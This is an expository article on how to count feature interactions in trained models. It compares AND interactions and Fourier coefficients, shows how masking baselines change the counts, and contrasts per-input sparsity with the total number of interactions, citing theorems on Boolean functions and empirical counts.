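# Per-instance versus global interaction sparsity in trained models

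## What does it mean for a model to use few interactions?

A machine-learning model turns an input with many features (the words of a sentence, the patches of an image, the columns of a table) into an output such as a score for one class. Part of that output comes from features acting alone, and the rest comes from interactions, which are effects that several features produce together and that differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, the word "good" makes a film review positive, but "not good" makes it negative. Researchers who break the outputs of trained neural networks into such effects usually find that a few of them account for almost the whole output on any one input. This finding alone does not show that the network as a whole is simple.

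A model can use few interactions on each input but many across all inputs. Suppose two models each use ten interactions on every input. Model A always uses the same ten, while model B uses a different ten each time, for a total of ten thousand after a thousand inputs. Any single prediction is equally easy to explain for both models, since there are ten effects to list. But a list of ten interactions covers everything model A does, while no short list covers model B. An auditor who tests model B on a sample of inputs therefore learns little about the interactions that appear only on other inputs.

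Before we can tell whether a model uses few interactions overall or just a few on each input, we have to decide what counts as an interaction, how large an interaction must be to matter, and when two inputs use the same one.

### Interactions and masking

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, a survey by Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), gives the most common formal definition. A function has an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that are each independent of at least one feature in the set. In $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_1x_2$, the last term makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, while the first two terms are main effects. The function $\sin(x_1+x_2)$ also contains an interaction, although it does not multiply the features. The order of an interaction is the number of features in its set, and counts in this literature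 generally include single features as interactions of order one.

Under this definition, a function as a whole either has an interaction or doesn't. The definition doesn't measure the interaction's size or how much it contributes on a particular input. To measure that contribution, researchers remove features from the input and record how the output changes.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so researchers "remove" a feature by masking it, which means replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used the feature's average over all samples for tables and photographs, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the whole object for parts of a 3D shape. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, replaced each word removed from a language model's input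 with a special mask token.

Masking every feature of an input $x$ except those in a set $T$ gives the masked input $x_T$, and $v(x_T)$ is the model's output on it. The masked function of $x$ maps each possible $T$ to $v(x_T)$. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ choices of $T$, so three features give 8 and twenty give more than a million. The output has to be a single number. Li and Zhang used the log odds of the correct class. Butler and colleagues used the raw score of the predicted class for classifiers and the perplexity of the original answer for text generators. Perplexity measures how improbable that answer is under the model.

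In an invented example, a sentiment model scores the review "not very good", with each of the three words as a feature. The score is in points and is positive for a favourable review. It is 0 whenever "good" is masked, 16 for "good" alone, 32 for "very good", −16 for "not good", and −8 for the full review. These eight outputs, four of which are zero, make up the entire masked function.

### The AND interaction

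The standard way to give each set of features its own share of the output is a formula from game theory, where it bears the name Harsanyi dividend. It measures what a coalition of players earns beyond what its smaller coalitions already earn. Mathematicians know the same quantity as the Möbius coefficient. For a set $S$ of features on the input $x$,

$$I(S\,|\,x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T).$$

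The interaction effect of a single feature is the model's output with only that feature kept, minus the output with everything masked. For a pair, it is the output with only those two features kept, minus the outputs with each one kept alone, plus the output with everything masked. The signs alternate in the same way for larger sets, which subtracts what their smaller subsets already contribute.

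In the example "good" has an effect of 16 − 0 = 16, and "not" and "very" have effects of 0. The pair "very good" has 32 − 0 − 16 + 0 = 16, and "not good" has −16 − 0 − 16 + 0 = −32. "Not very" has 0. For all three words the formula gives

−8 − 0 − (−16) − 32 + 0 + 0 + 16 − 0 = −8.

The effects of the single words and the pairs add up to 0 for the full review, but the actual score is −8, so the effect of the triple must be −8. The effects of all the sets then add up to the output, 16 + 16 − 32 − 8 = −8. The same is true of every masked version if we count only the sets whose words are all still there. For "very good", the sum is 16 + 16 = 32. Each effect is called an AND interaction because it enters the sum only when every feature of its set is present.

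Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, proved that the effects add up in this way on all $2^n$ masked versions of any input, and they presented the result as a guarantee that the interactions faithfully describe the network. The theorem is correct, but it carries less weight than that description suggests, because the formula converts $2^n$ outputs into $2^n$ effects without loss for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers. Li and Zhang themselves asked whether the effects might be a mere mathematical transformation. Any evidence about trained models has to come from the sizes of the effects, especially from how many are close to zero.

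Tsang and colleagues note that, under the definition by exclusion, an interaction among three features implies an interaction in each pair of them. This is not true of AND interactions. In the example, "not very" has an effect of exactly 0, yet the triple that contains it has an effect of −8. The number of AND interactions is the number of terms in one particular sum, and more groups of features than that can depend on each other in some way.

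The number of interactions also depends on the choice of baseline. For example, suppose a model multiplies two numbers and the input is (3, 2). If the baseline is zero for both features, every output is 0 except the unmasked one, which is 6, so the model has a single interaction, of order two. If the baseline is one for both, the four outputs are 1, 3, 2 and 6, which gives a constant of 1, an effect of 2 for the first feature, 1 for the second and 2 for the pair. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They start from the average value of each feature and then adjust the baseline within a small range to make the effects sparser, so the sparsity they report depends on both the network and the baseline.

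Some counts include OR interactions as well as AND interactions. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, add OR interactions, which contribute when at least one feature in the set is present. This greatly reduces the number of terms when features can substitute for each other. For example, a single OR interaction over five features is equivalent to 31 AND interactions. Zhang and colleagues then search for the mixture of ANDs and ORs with the smallest total effect, subject to a tolerance on the fit. This is reasonable if the aim is a short explanation, but the search favors small counts, and applying the Harsanyi formula directly to the same network may well give larger ones.

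### The Fourier coefficient

A second family of methods writes the same masked function as a sum of parity functions. The parity function of a set $T$ equals +1 when an even number of the features in $T$ are present and −1 when an odd number are, which makes it a form of exclusive-or (XOR). The weight on each parity function is its Fourier coefficient. In the notation of Butler and colleagues, with $S$ running over the sets of kept features,

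$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, v(x_S), \qquad v(x_S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Every function of on/off features has exactly one expansion of this kind, as O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. The coefficient of a non-empty set is half the difference between the mean output over masks that keep an even number of its features and the mean over masks that keep an odd number. For "not" in the example, the four outputs without the word average 12 and the four with it average −6, so the difference is 18 and the coefficient is 9.

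| Set of words | Output with only these kept | AND interaction | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| not | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| very | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| good | 16 | 16 | −3 |
| not, very | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good | −16 | −32 | −9 |
| very, good | 32 | 16 | 3 |
| not, very, good | −8 | −8 | 1 |

The two right-hand columns describe the same function. Four of its AND interactions are non-zero, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero. "Few interactions" therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify which of the two forms we are counting in.

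The advantage of the Fourier form is that its squared coefficients, excluding the one for the empty set, add up to the variance of the output over all masks. In the example that variance is 191, and the coefficients for "not" and "not, good" account for 162 of it, or 85 percent. A formula that keeps only these two and the constant would therefore score 0.85 on $R^2$, the usual measure of faithfulness, which is the share of the variance that a simplified formula reproduces. But a formula can fit well on average over all masks and still be inaccurate on the unmasked input. This one gives −15 for the full review, where the true score is −8.

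The two forms also differ in their sensitivity to noise. An AND interaction of order ten adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks, so small errors tend to cancel. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for using Fourier coefficients on long texts, after an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius coefficients had failed in practice.

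### From one input to many

Effects computed from a real network are almost never exactly zero, so counting interactions requires a threshold. An interaction is salient on a given input if the size of its effect exceeds that threshold. Li and Zhang set the threshold at 5 percent of the largest effect on the same input. In the example that is 1.6 points, and all four non-zero AND interactions exceed it. At 30 percent, the strictest setting in their comparison of different networks, the threshold would be 9.6 points and the triple would not count. Zhang and colleagues instead use one threshold for all inputs of a model, set at 2 percent of the average gap between the output on a full input and on a fully masked one. If the model barely responds to an input, the fixed threshold may leave no salient interactions, whereas the relative threshold always leaves at least one because the largest effect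 exceeds it.

The active set $\Omega_x$ of an input $x$ consists of its salient interactions. A model has per-instance sparsity if each input's active set is small compared with the number of possible interactions. Zhang and colleagues report that different models average between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input, out of one or two thousand candidates.

The pooled set is the union of the active sets over all the inputs considered. It is at least as large as the largest active set and at most as large as the sum of their sizes. Model A's pooled set has ten members no matter how many inputs are considered, while model B's has ten thousand after a thousand inputs.

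The activation frequency of an interaction is the share of inputs on which it is salient. The activation frequencies of all interactions add up to the average size of an active set, because both count every salient interaction on every input and divide by the number of inputs. For example, model A might have ten interactions with a frequency of 1, while model B has ten thousand with a frequency of one in a thousand. Both sums equal 10, so the two models have the same average count per input, and distinguishing them requires the individual frequencies or the size of the pooled set.

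Global sparsity means that one small, fixed collection of interactions describes the model on all inputs. The weaker version fixes only the feature sets, so the size of each effect may vary from input to input. Li and Zhang look for a dictionary of interactions in this weaker sense. The stronger version also requires a single formula that gives the sizes on all inputs. Model A, as described so far, meets the weaker condition and may or may not meet the stronger one.

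Pooling also assumes that a set of features means the same thing on different inputs. This holds for tables, where each column has a fixed meaning, but often fails for images. Ren and colleagues give the example of a group of pixels that covers the head in a picture of a cat. In a picture of a bus, the same pixels probably form no pattern, and their joint effect is close to zero. Li and Zhang avoid this problem for 3D models of motorbikes by using labelled parts such as the seat, the light and the front wheel as features, so that "light and front wheel" refers to the same set on every motorbike. Without such alignment, a pooled set can grow just because objects appear in different positions. It can also grow because effects near the threshold cross it on some inputs but not others. A large pooled set is therefore weak evidence of a complicated model until both causes are ruled out.

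### Few interactions and interactions of low order

Papers on this subject often mention together that interactions are few and that each involves few features. Kang and colleagues define these properties separately. They call a masked function sparse if most of its Fourier coefficients are close to zero, and low-degree if its large coefficients belong to small sets. Neither property implies the other. A model that responds only when twenty particular features are all present has a single AND interaction of order twenty. A model with fifty features that uses every individual feature, pair and triple has 20,875 interactions, none above order three.

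Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, also treat the order of interactions separately from their number. They assume that interactions above a certain order have no effect, but their proof that an input has few salient interactions needs further conditions on how the average output changes as more features are restored.

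Limiting the order of interactions does limit the size of the pooled set, because it reduces the number of interactions available to any input, but the limit is loose. With fifty features and no interaction above order three, 20,875 interactions are possible, and model B's ten thousand would be less than half of them.

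## Can a model use few interactions on every input and still have many overall?

A model can use ten interactions on every input and half a million overall. Even an ordinary model can do this, such as one that adds up a weight for each pair of words in a text. The maximum total depends on how rarely a single interaction can occur, and for some models the type of output limits how rare an interaction can be.

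### Each effect is one value of a global component

Suppose the baseline is the same for every input. The masked input $x_T$ then consists of the values of $x$ for the features in $T$ and fixed stand-ins for the rest, so $v(x_T)$ depends only on the features in $T$. The formula for the AND interaction $I(S\,|\,x)$ uses only masks that keep some or all of $S$ and nothing else. The effect therefore depends only on the values of the features in $S$, and we can write it as a function $f_S(x_S)$ that is the same function for all inputs. Because the effects of all sets add up to the output,

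$$v(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = I(S\,|\,x).$$

Each $f_S$ is a global component, a part of the model's function that depends on exactly the features in $S$. Computing the AND interactions of one input means evaluating every global component at that input.

In the review "not very good", the pair "not" and "good" had an effect of −32. Every mask in the formula for this effect removes the middle word, so the pair has the same effect in any three-word review that starts with "not" and ends with "good". Changing the middle word can change only the effects of sets that include it.

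Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved a more general version. They call a masked function subset-compliant if it equals the model's output when nothing is missing and its value for a set $S$ depends only on the features in $S$. A fixed baseline meets this condition, as do the two common ways of averaging over data, which differ in whether they account for correlations between the missing and present features. For any subset-compliant masked function, the Harsanyi dividends are components that add up to the model. Conversely, every way of splitting a model into such components corresponds to one subset-compliant masked function. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing one of many decompositions of the whole model.

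The same result clarifies Shapley values, the most widely used scores for explaining single predictions, which divide the output among individual features. A feature's Shapley value is its own component, plus half of each pair component that includes it, a third of each triple, and so on. In the example, "not" gets 0 − 32/2 − 8/3, or about −18.7, while "very" and "good" get about 5.3 each, and the three add up to −8. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that, contrary to a common belief, these values depend on the coordinates of the explained point and not on its neighbourhood. They are "local" only in the sense that they belong to one input. A model could behave quite differently on inputs very close to $x$ without changing the Shapley values at $x$, provided its outputs on the masked versions of $x$ stayed the same.

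*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) distinguishes local from global explanations by what each term may depend on. In a global explanation, the term for a set of features depends only on the values of those features, so two inputs that share those values get the same term. In a local explanation, the term may depend on the whole input. By this test, AND interactions with a fixed baseline form a global explanation, even though we compute them one input at a time, while Shapley values are local because they combine many components into one number.

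That folding can hide effects. Hiabu and colleagues take the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean zero and variance one and their correlation is 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the Shapley value of the first feature is 0 because its own component, 0.4, cancels with its half of the pair component, −0.4. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that a local explanation that lists every interaction is already a global one.

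A list of interactions for one input contains only one value of each component, and a component can be zero on this input but large on another. With a fixed baseline, a component is exactly zero whenever one of its features is at its baseline value, because masking that feature changes nothing and the terms of the formula cancel in pairs. Suppose the features record which words of a vocabulary are present and the baseline is "absent". Then at most $2^m - 1$ components are non-zero on an input with $m$ words present, however many components the model has. Some per-instance sparsity therefore comes from the inputs and would appear even in a model with random weights.

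### Where the link breaks

The link fails if the baseline depends on the rest of the input. For example, Li and Zhang use the centre of the whole object as the baseline for the parts of a 3D shape. Moving a motorbike's front wheel moves the centre, which changes the baseline for the seat and the light. The joint effect of the seat and light then depends on the wheel too, so strictly speaking there is no component for the seat and light alone.

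The link also fails if the measured output changes with the input. Researchers who explain the score of the correct class measure a different function for each class, so the link holds only among inputs of the same class. When they measure the perplexity of a text generator's original answer, the function differs for each prompt, and equal feature sets on two prompts need not refer to the same component. Refitting the decomposition on every input has a similar effect. A search for the shortest mixture of ANDs and ORs may split the same behaviour differently from one input to the next.

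Estimation error can have the same effect in practice. Baselines that average over data require samples, and Bordt and von Luxburg tested how many are needed, using a checkerboard function whose only true component involves $k$ features. With few samples, they found spurious lower-order effects. For $k = 3$, these vanished as the number of samples grew. For $k = 7$, they could reliably detect the true effect, but estimating it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples. If each input gets its own small sample, these errors differ between inputs and inflate the pooled set of interactions.

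Fourier coefficients of the masked function need separate care, because they do not have this link even with a fixed baseline. Substituting the AND interactions into the Fourier formula gives

$$F(T) = (-1)^{|T|}\sum_{U \supseteq T} 2^{-|U|}\, I(U\,|\,x).$$

A set's Fourier coefficient includes the effects of all the larger sets that contain it. For "not" and "good", the formula gives −32/4 − 8/8 = −9, where the second term comes from the triple. If we replace "very" with another word, the pair's AND interaction stays at −32, but its Fourier coefficient may change. So we cannot treat a coefficient that SPEX finds on one text as a property of those words in every text.

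We can still get a global Fourier expansion by taking it once over the model's own on/off inputs, instead of over the masks of one input. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, show that this expansion is a special case of the functional analysis of variance, a classical way to split a function into components. It assumes that all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely. They derive different components for other input distributions, so the number of global Fourier terms depends on the assumed distribution, much as the number of AND interactions depends on the baseline.

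### How rare can an interaction be?

Once the components are the same for all inputs, we can count how many of them a set of inputs uses. Let $p_S$ be the activation frequency of the interaction $S$. As in the comparison of models A and B, the frequencies add up to the average size of an active set:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Omega_x| = \sum_S p_S.$$

If every interaction in the pooled set has a frequency of at least $p_{\min}$, the right-hand side is at least $p_{\min}$ times the size of the pooled set. Dividing gives

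$$|\text{pooled set}| \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\Omega_x|}{p_{\min}}.$$

The two sides are equal when all interactions are equally frequent. Both formulas hold for any threshold, whether or not some interactions tend to appear together.

The average count per input therefore can't limit the total unless we also know a minimum frequency for the interactions. With an average of ten, at most 1,000 interactions can be salient on at least 1% of inputs, and at most 100 on at least 10%, but there is no limit on the number of rarer ones. Testing a sample of $N$ inputs doesn't give us a useful minimum. Any interaction that appears in the sample has a frequency of at least $1/N$ there, so the bound is $N$ times the average, which holds for any model.

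Consider a model that scores texts by the words they contain. The vocabulary has 1,000 words, each text contains five different ones, and the score is

$$v(x) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,x_i x_j,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and all the weights are of similar size. With a zero baseline, the AND interactions of a text are the pairs of words in it. Five words form ten pairs, so every text has exactly ten salient interactions. The whole vocabulary has 499,500 pairs. If all sets of five words are equally likely, each pair has an activation frequency of 10/499,500, or about 0.00002, and the bound gives 499,500 exactly.

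Model A also uses ten interactions per input, but they are always the same ten. If they are pairs too, the difference between the two models appears only when we collect interactions from several inputs.

| Random inputs examined | Distinct pairs found, ten fixed pairs | Distinct pairs found, pair-weight model | Chance that a pair on the next input is already on the list, pair-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
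| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 9,900 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 90,600 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 432,000 | 86% |

After 1,000 texts, nearly every pair found is still new, since the 10,000 observed pairs include only about 100 repeats. An auditor who has fully studied those texts knows 2 percent of the interactions that matter on the next one. Real vocabularies are less extreme because common words would make some pairs recur often, though many pairs would still be rare. How much a trained model's active sets overlap across inputs has to be measured.

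A model with a large pooled set of interactions can still be simple in another way, such as having a short description. Suppose each weight is a product, $w_{ij} = a_i a_j$. The model still has 499,500 interactions, but 1,000 numbers now determine all of them, and the score is $\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\sum_i a_i x_i\right)^2 - \sum_i a_i^2 x_i\right]$. Bordt and von Luxburg make a similar observation about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples. On their data sets, these classifiers relied heavily on interactions among many features, but you can explain any one of their predictions by pointing to a handful of examples.

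### Trees and low-order models

The pair-weight model has many interactions overall because its vocabulary is large. A decision tree is a natural test of whether a tighter structure would keep the total small. It starts at a root, tests one feature at each node, and follows one branch until it reaches a leaf that holds the output.

In a decision tree of depth $d$, an input passes through at most $d$ tests, and their results determine the output. But a full tree has $2^d - 1$ internal nodes, and each can test a different feature. A tree of depth 10 therefore uses at most ten features for any one input but may depend on 1,023 in all.

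The number of Fourier coefficients grows faster. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, explain this by writing a tree in terms of its two subtrees. If the root tests feature $i$, then

$$t(x) = \frac{1+(-1)^{x_i}}{2}\,t_{\text{left}}(x) + \frac{1-(-1)^{x_i}}{2}\,t_{\text{right}}(x).$$

Each coefficient of a subtree enters the whole tree twice, once for its original set and once for that set with the root's feature $i$ added or removed. The whole tree therefore has at most twice as many coefficients as its two subtrees combined. This bound grows by a factor of four per level, so a tree of depth $d$ has at most $4^d$ coefficients. If all the nodes test different features and the leaf values have no special relation to one another, the tree has exactly $(4^d-1)/3$ coefficients besides the constant, or 349,525 at depth 10.

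Lopsided trees have fewer coefficients. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) bounds the number for a tree of depth $d$ by the number of leaves times $2^d$, so a tree of depth 10 with only 20 leaves has at most 20,480. For a sum of $T$ trees, as in a random forest, Gorji and colleagues multiply the single-tree bound by $T$. Trees also restrict which features can interact. If one tree uses features 1 and 2 and another uses 3, 4 and 5, only 10 of the 31 non-empty sets of the five features can have a component. Hiabu and colleagues use this restriction to compute decompositions of tree models exactly.

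Limiting only the order allows even more interactions overall. The degree of a function is the highest order among its non-zero interactions, and it is the same whether we count AND interactions or Fourier coefficients. A function of degree $d$ on $n$ on/off features has at most one non-zero coefficient for each set of up to $d$ features, so the maximum number grows as $n^d$ for fixed $d$. For degree 2 and 1,000 features, the maximum is 500,501, including the constant and the single features, and the pair-weight model comes close to it.

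### Yes/no outputs are different

All these totals grow either with the number of available features or exponentially with $d$. If the output can take only two values, the total no longer grows with the number of available features, and a function that is simple on every input can depend on only a limited number of them.

Two theorems limit the number of relevant features, which are those whose value changes the output on at least one input. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of features that would change the output if we flipped them one at a time, and the sensitivity $s$ of the function is the largest such number over all $2^n$ inputs. Simon proved in 1983 that a yes/no function has at most $s\,4^s$ relevant features. About a decade later, Nisan and Szegedy proved in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials* that it has at most $d\,2^{d-1}$, where $d$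 is the degree of the real polynomial that represents the function.

Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, removed the factor $d$ and obtained a bound of $6.614\cdot 2^d$. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures of Boolean functions*, lowered the constant to 4.394. He also proved that if, on every input, the values of some $C$ features are enough to fix the output, then the function has at most $\tfrac12\,4^C$ relevant features.

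| Quantity that is small | Most relevant features overall | If it equals 4 | If it equals 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth $d$ of a decision tree | $2^d-1$ | 15 | 1,023 |
| Degree $d$ (Nisan and Szegedy) | $d\,2^{d-1}$ | 32 | 5,120 |
| Degree $d$ (Chiarelli and colleagues) | $6.614\cdot 2^d$ | 105 | 6,772 |
| Degree $d$ (Wellens) | $4.394\cdot 2^d$ | 70 | 4,499 |
| Sensitivity $s$ (Simon) | $s\,4^s$ | 1,024 | 10,485,760 |
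| Features $C$ that fix the output | $\tfrac12\,4^C$ | 128 | 524,288 |

The oldest of the three degree bounds is still the best up to degree 8. Chiarelli and colleagues also construct yes/no functions of degree $d$ with $3\cdot 2^{d-1}-2$ relevant features (1,534 at degree 10), so no future bound can improve on $4.394\cdot 2^d$ by more than a constant factor.

The proof of the Nisan–Szegedy theorem applies the earlier counting argument to features. A feature's influence is the share of inputs on which flipping it changes the output. The influences add up to the average sensitivity, just as activation frequencies add up to the average size of an active set. *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables in a bounded degree Boolean function* (2019) summarises the two facts that complete the proof. First, the influences of a yes/no function of degree $d$ add up to at most $d$. Second,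 every relevant feature has an influence of at least $1/2^{d-1}$, because the change from flipping it is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, and such a polynomial is nonzero on at least that share of inputs unless it is zero everywhere. Dividing the maximum total by the minimum influence shows that there are at most $d\,2^{d-1}$ relevant features.

Simon's theorem follows in the same way. Wellens shows that a relevant feature has an influence of at least $1/4^{s-1}$. Since the average sensitivity is at most $s$, there are at most $s\,4^{s-1}$ relevant features, a quarter of Simon's figure. Both proofs combine a low average with a lower bound on the frequencies. The pair-weight model has the low average but no useful lower bound.

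The number of interactions has a matching limit. If we code the two outputs as +1 and −1, every AND interaction is a sum of outputs with plus or minus signs, so it is an integer, and an even one for any non-empty set. The formula that converts AND interactions into Fourier coefficients then makes each coefficient a multiple of $2/2^d$. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most $4^{d-1}$ coefficients are nonzero, no matter how many features are available.

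### Why a model's scores escape these limits

Most models under study produce a score, and explanations usually concern that score. Nisan and Szegedy's theorem does not hold for scores, even at degree one. A yes/no function of degree one depends on a single feature, but the sum of $n$ features also has degree one, and all $n$ matter on every input. At degree two, a yes/no function can have at most four relevant features, while the pair-weight model has 1,000.

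For a score, the argument fails at the step that limits the total influence. When outputs are +1 and −1, every change has the same size, so the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, each multiplied by the order of its set, equals the average number of features that matter on an input. This number cannot exceed $d$ because the squares add up to 1. For a score, the same sum measures the average squared size of the changes, so any number of features can matter at once if each matters a little.

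Simon's theorem fails for a different reason. Its proof depends only on whether two outputs are equal, so it also works for scores if every change counts, however small. But flipping almost any feature changes a network's score at least slightly, so the network's sensitivity is close to the total number of features and the theorem is uninformative. If we ignore small changes, as every count of salient interactions does, the theorem no longer holds.

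In an invented model, each of 1,000 on/off features has its own reference input, and any two reference inputs differ in at least ten features. A feature that is on adds one point to the score if all other features match its reference input. It adds a quarter of a point less for each one that differs, and nothing once four or more differ. Flipping any feature changes the score by a full point on some input. Yet no input has more than one feature whose flip changes the score by more than half a point, because the regions in which different features matter never touch. The model therefore depends on all 1,000 features, whereas a yes/no function with a sensitivity of one depends on only one.

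The theorems do apply to the decision a classifier makes from its score, but the bounds then depend on the degree or sensitivity of the decision, which can be much higher than that of the score. For example, the score behind "is the sum of these 1,000 features above 500?" has degree one. The yes/no answer depends on all 1,000 features, so its degree must be at least 8, because a yes/no function of degree 7 can depend on at most $7\cdot 2^6 = 448$ features.

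The limits also weaken when features have more than two values. In *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, Valyuzhenich (2026) proved a bound of order $q^d$ for features with $q$ values, such as $2.854\cdot 3^d$ for three values. If each position in a text can hold any of 50,000 tokens, the general formula allows about 100,000 relevant positions at degree two, so it rules out little for texts of ordinary length.

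Even yes/no functions come closer to the pair-weight model when most features are off on any given input, just as most words are absent from any given text. For example, if 1,000 features are each on with probability 1 in 10,000, a function might check whether at least one is on. The answer equals the sum of the features unless two or more are on, which happens on about 0.5 percent of inputs. So a degree-one function almost always gives the right answer, although the answer depends on all 1,000 features. Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2024), in *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube*, proved that on such inputs, any yes/no function close to a low-degree function is also close to a sparse junta, which may depend on many features overall but has only a bounded number of non-zero terms on a typical input.

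### Few deciding features, many AND interactions

Even a function with a yes/no output can depend on far fewer bits for any one input than it does overall. One example is the multiplexer, a standard circuit, with three address bits and eight data bits. The address bits encode a number from 0 to 7, and the output is the data bit with that number. On any input, the three address bits and the selected data bit are enough to determine the output, but all eleven bits matter across the full set of inputs.

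This is within the limits in the table, which allow up to 15 features for a tree of depth four and 32 for degree four. The gap widens quickly with size. With ten address bits, 11 bits fix the output on any input, while 1,034 matter overall. Circuits of this kind are also close to the limit set by Simon's theorem. Prūsis and Vihrovs (2024), in *Boolean Functions with Minimal Spectral Sensitivity*, combined the multiplexer with an error-correcting code to build functions of $n$ features whose sensitivity is about half the base-two logarithm of $n$. Wellens notes that in most known functions of low sensitivity, almost all the features belong to a group in which no two matter on the same input. The multiplexer's data bits form such a group, since only one of them can affect the output at any address.

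We also can't ignore the data bits that rarely matter, because together they matter often. If we keep the three address bits and only four of the eight data bits, we have to guess the output on half of all inputs and get it wrong on a quarter. Kane (2013), in *Low-Depth Decision Tree That Is Not an Approximate Junta*, proved a related result for decision trees in which switching a feature on can never turn a yes into a no. He constructed such trees of depth $d$ for which any fixed set of features gives the wrong answer on a constant share of inputs if the size of the set grows more slowly than an exponential in $\sqrt d$.

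The number of AND interactions is different from the number of deciding bits. With one address bit $a$ and two data bits $y_0$ and $y_1$, the output is $(1-a)\,y_0 + a\,y_1 = y_0 - a\,y_0 + a\,y_1$, which has three AND interactions with a zero baseline. Each additional address bit triples the count, so the multiplexer with three address bits has 27. It also has 64 nonzero Fourier coefficients when we code its output as +1 and −1, the maximum for a yes/no function of degree four.

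Suppose all eight data bits are on. At address 000, the only active AND interaction is the single data bit $y_0$, because every other interaction involves an address bit that is off. An address with one bit on has 3 active interactions, and an address with two has 9. At address 111, all 27 are active. Fourteen of them contribute +1 and thirteen contribute −1, so the output is 1. At every address, four bits determine the output, namely the three address bits and the data bit they select.

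If all 2,048 possible inputs are equally likely, an input has 4 active interactions on average. The rarest interactions involve all three address bits and one data bit, so each is active on 1/16 of inputs. The counting bound is therefore 4 × 16 = 64, while the true total is 27.

The long list at address 111 comes from the masking. Masking an address bit changes the address, so the masked input returns a different data bit. The AND interactions therefore include the contributions of all eight data bits, although only one of them affects the output while the address stays at 111. If the baseline for the address bits were 1 instead of 0, the counts would swap, with 27 active interactions at address 000 and one at address 111.

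## How many interactions does a trained model use on one input?

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which counts AND and OR interactions, found that trained networks average between ten and eighty salient interactions on an input divided into ten parts. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, which counts Fourier coefficients, found that a formula with about 100 terms reproduces roughly three quarters of the variation in a classifier's score on film reviews of several hundred words. Both results describe masked versions of one input at a time, and both depend heavily on choices the researchers make before counting.

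### Counts on ten parts

Zhang and colleagues obtained their averages of 10.2 to 79.1 from image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, a classifier of 3D shapes. They used 1,000 photographs, 100 sentences and 100 motorbike shapes. For each photograph, they divided an early layer of the network into a grid of 25 blocks and used the ten most active blocks as features. For each sentence, they picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. For each motorbike, they used nine labelled parts. Ten features form 1,024 sets, and each set can have both an AND effect and an OR effect, so there are 2,048 candidate interactions. With nine features, there are 1,024.

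The search for the mixture of ANDs and ORs with the smallest total effect uses a tolerance on each masked output equal to the 2 percent threshold for a salient effect. The 100 largest effects and a constant reproduce the outputs on all masked versions with an $R^2$ of about 0.997. By comparison, if the 1,024 outputs for ten features were independent random numbers, their 100 largest Fourier coefficients would reproduce only about 43 percent of the variance.

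The fit doesn't show that the salient interactions are enough by themselves, because the test used 100 terms, more than any model's average count. For the model that averaged 10.2 salient interactions, that is about ten times as many. An average of 79.1 is small next to 2,048, but ten features have only 10 single effects and 45 pairs, so that average could include all of these and two dozen larger sets.

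Earlier counts by overlapping teams from the same group are similar. In 2023, Ren and colleagues tested three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B), again with ten words per sentence, and found that they used averages of 28.7, 50.5 and 30.1 out of 1,024 AND interactions per sentence. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, found about 21.8 AND and OR interactions per handwritten digit and 45.6 per small photograph. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, give 50 to 150 as the typical range. These figures don't establish a trend, because the thresholds and the types of interaction differ. Counts can also vary widely within one model. For OPT-1.3B the standard deviation was 52.4, almost twice the mean, so some sentences had far more interactions than average.

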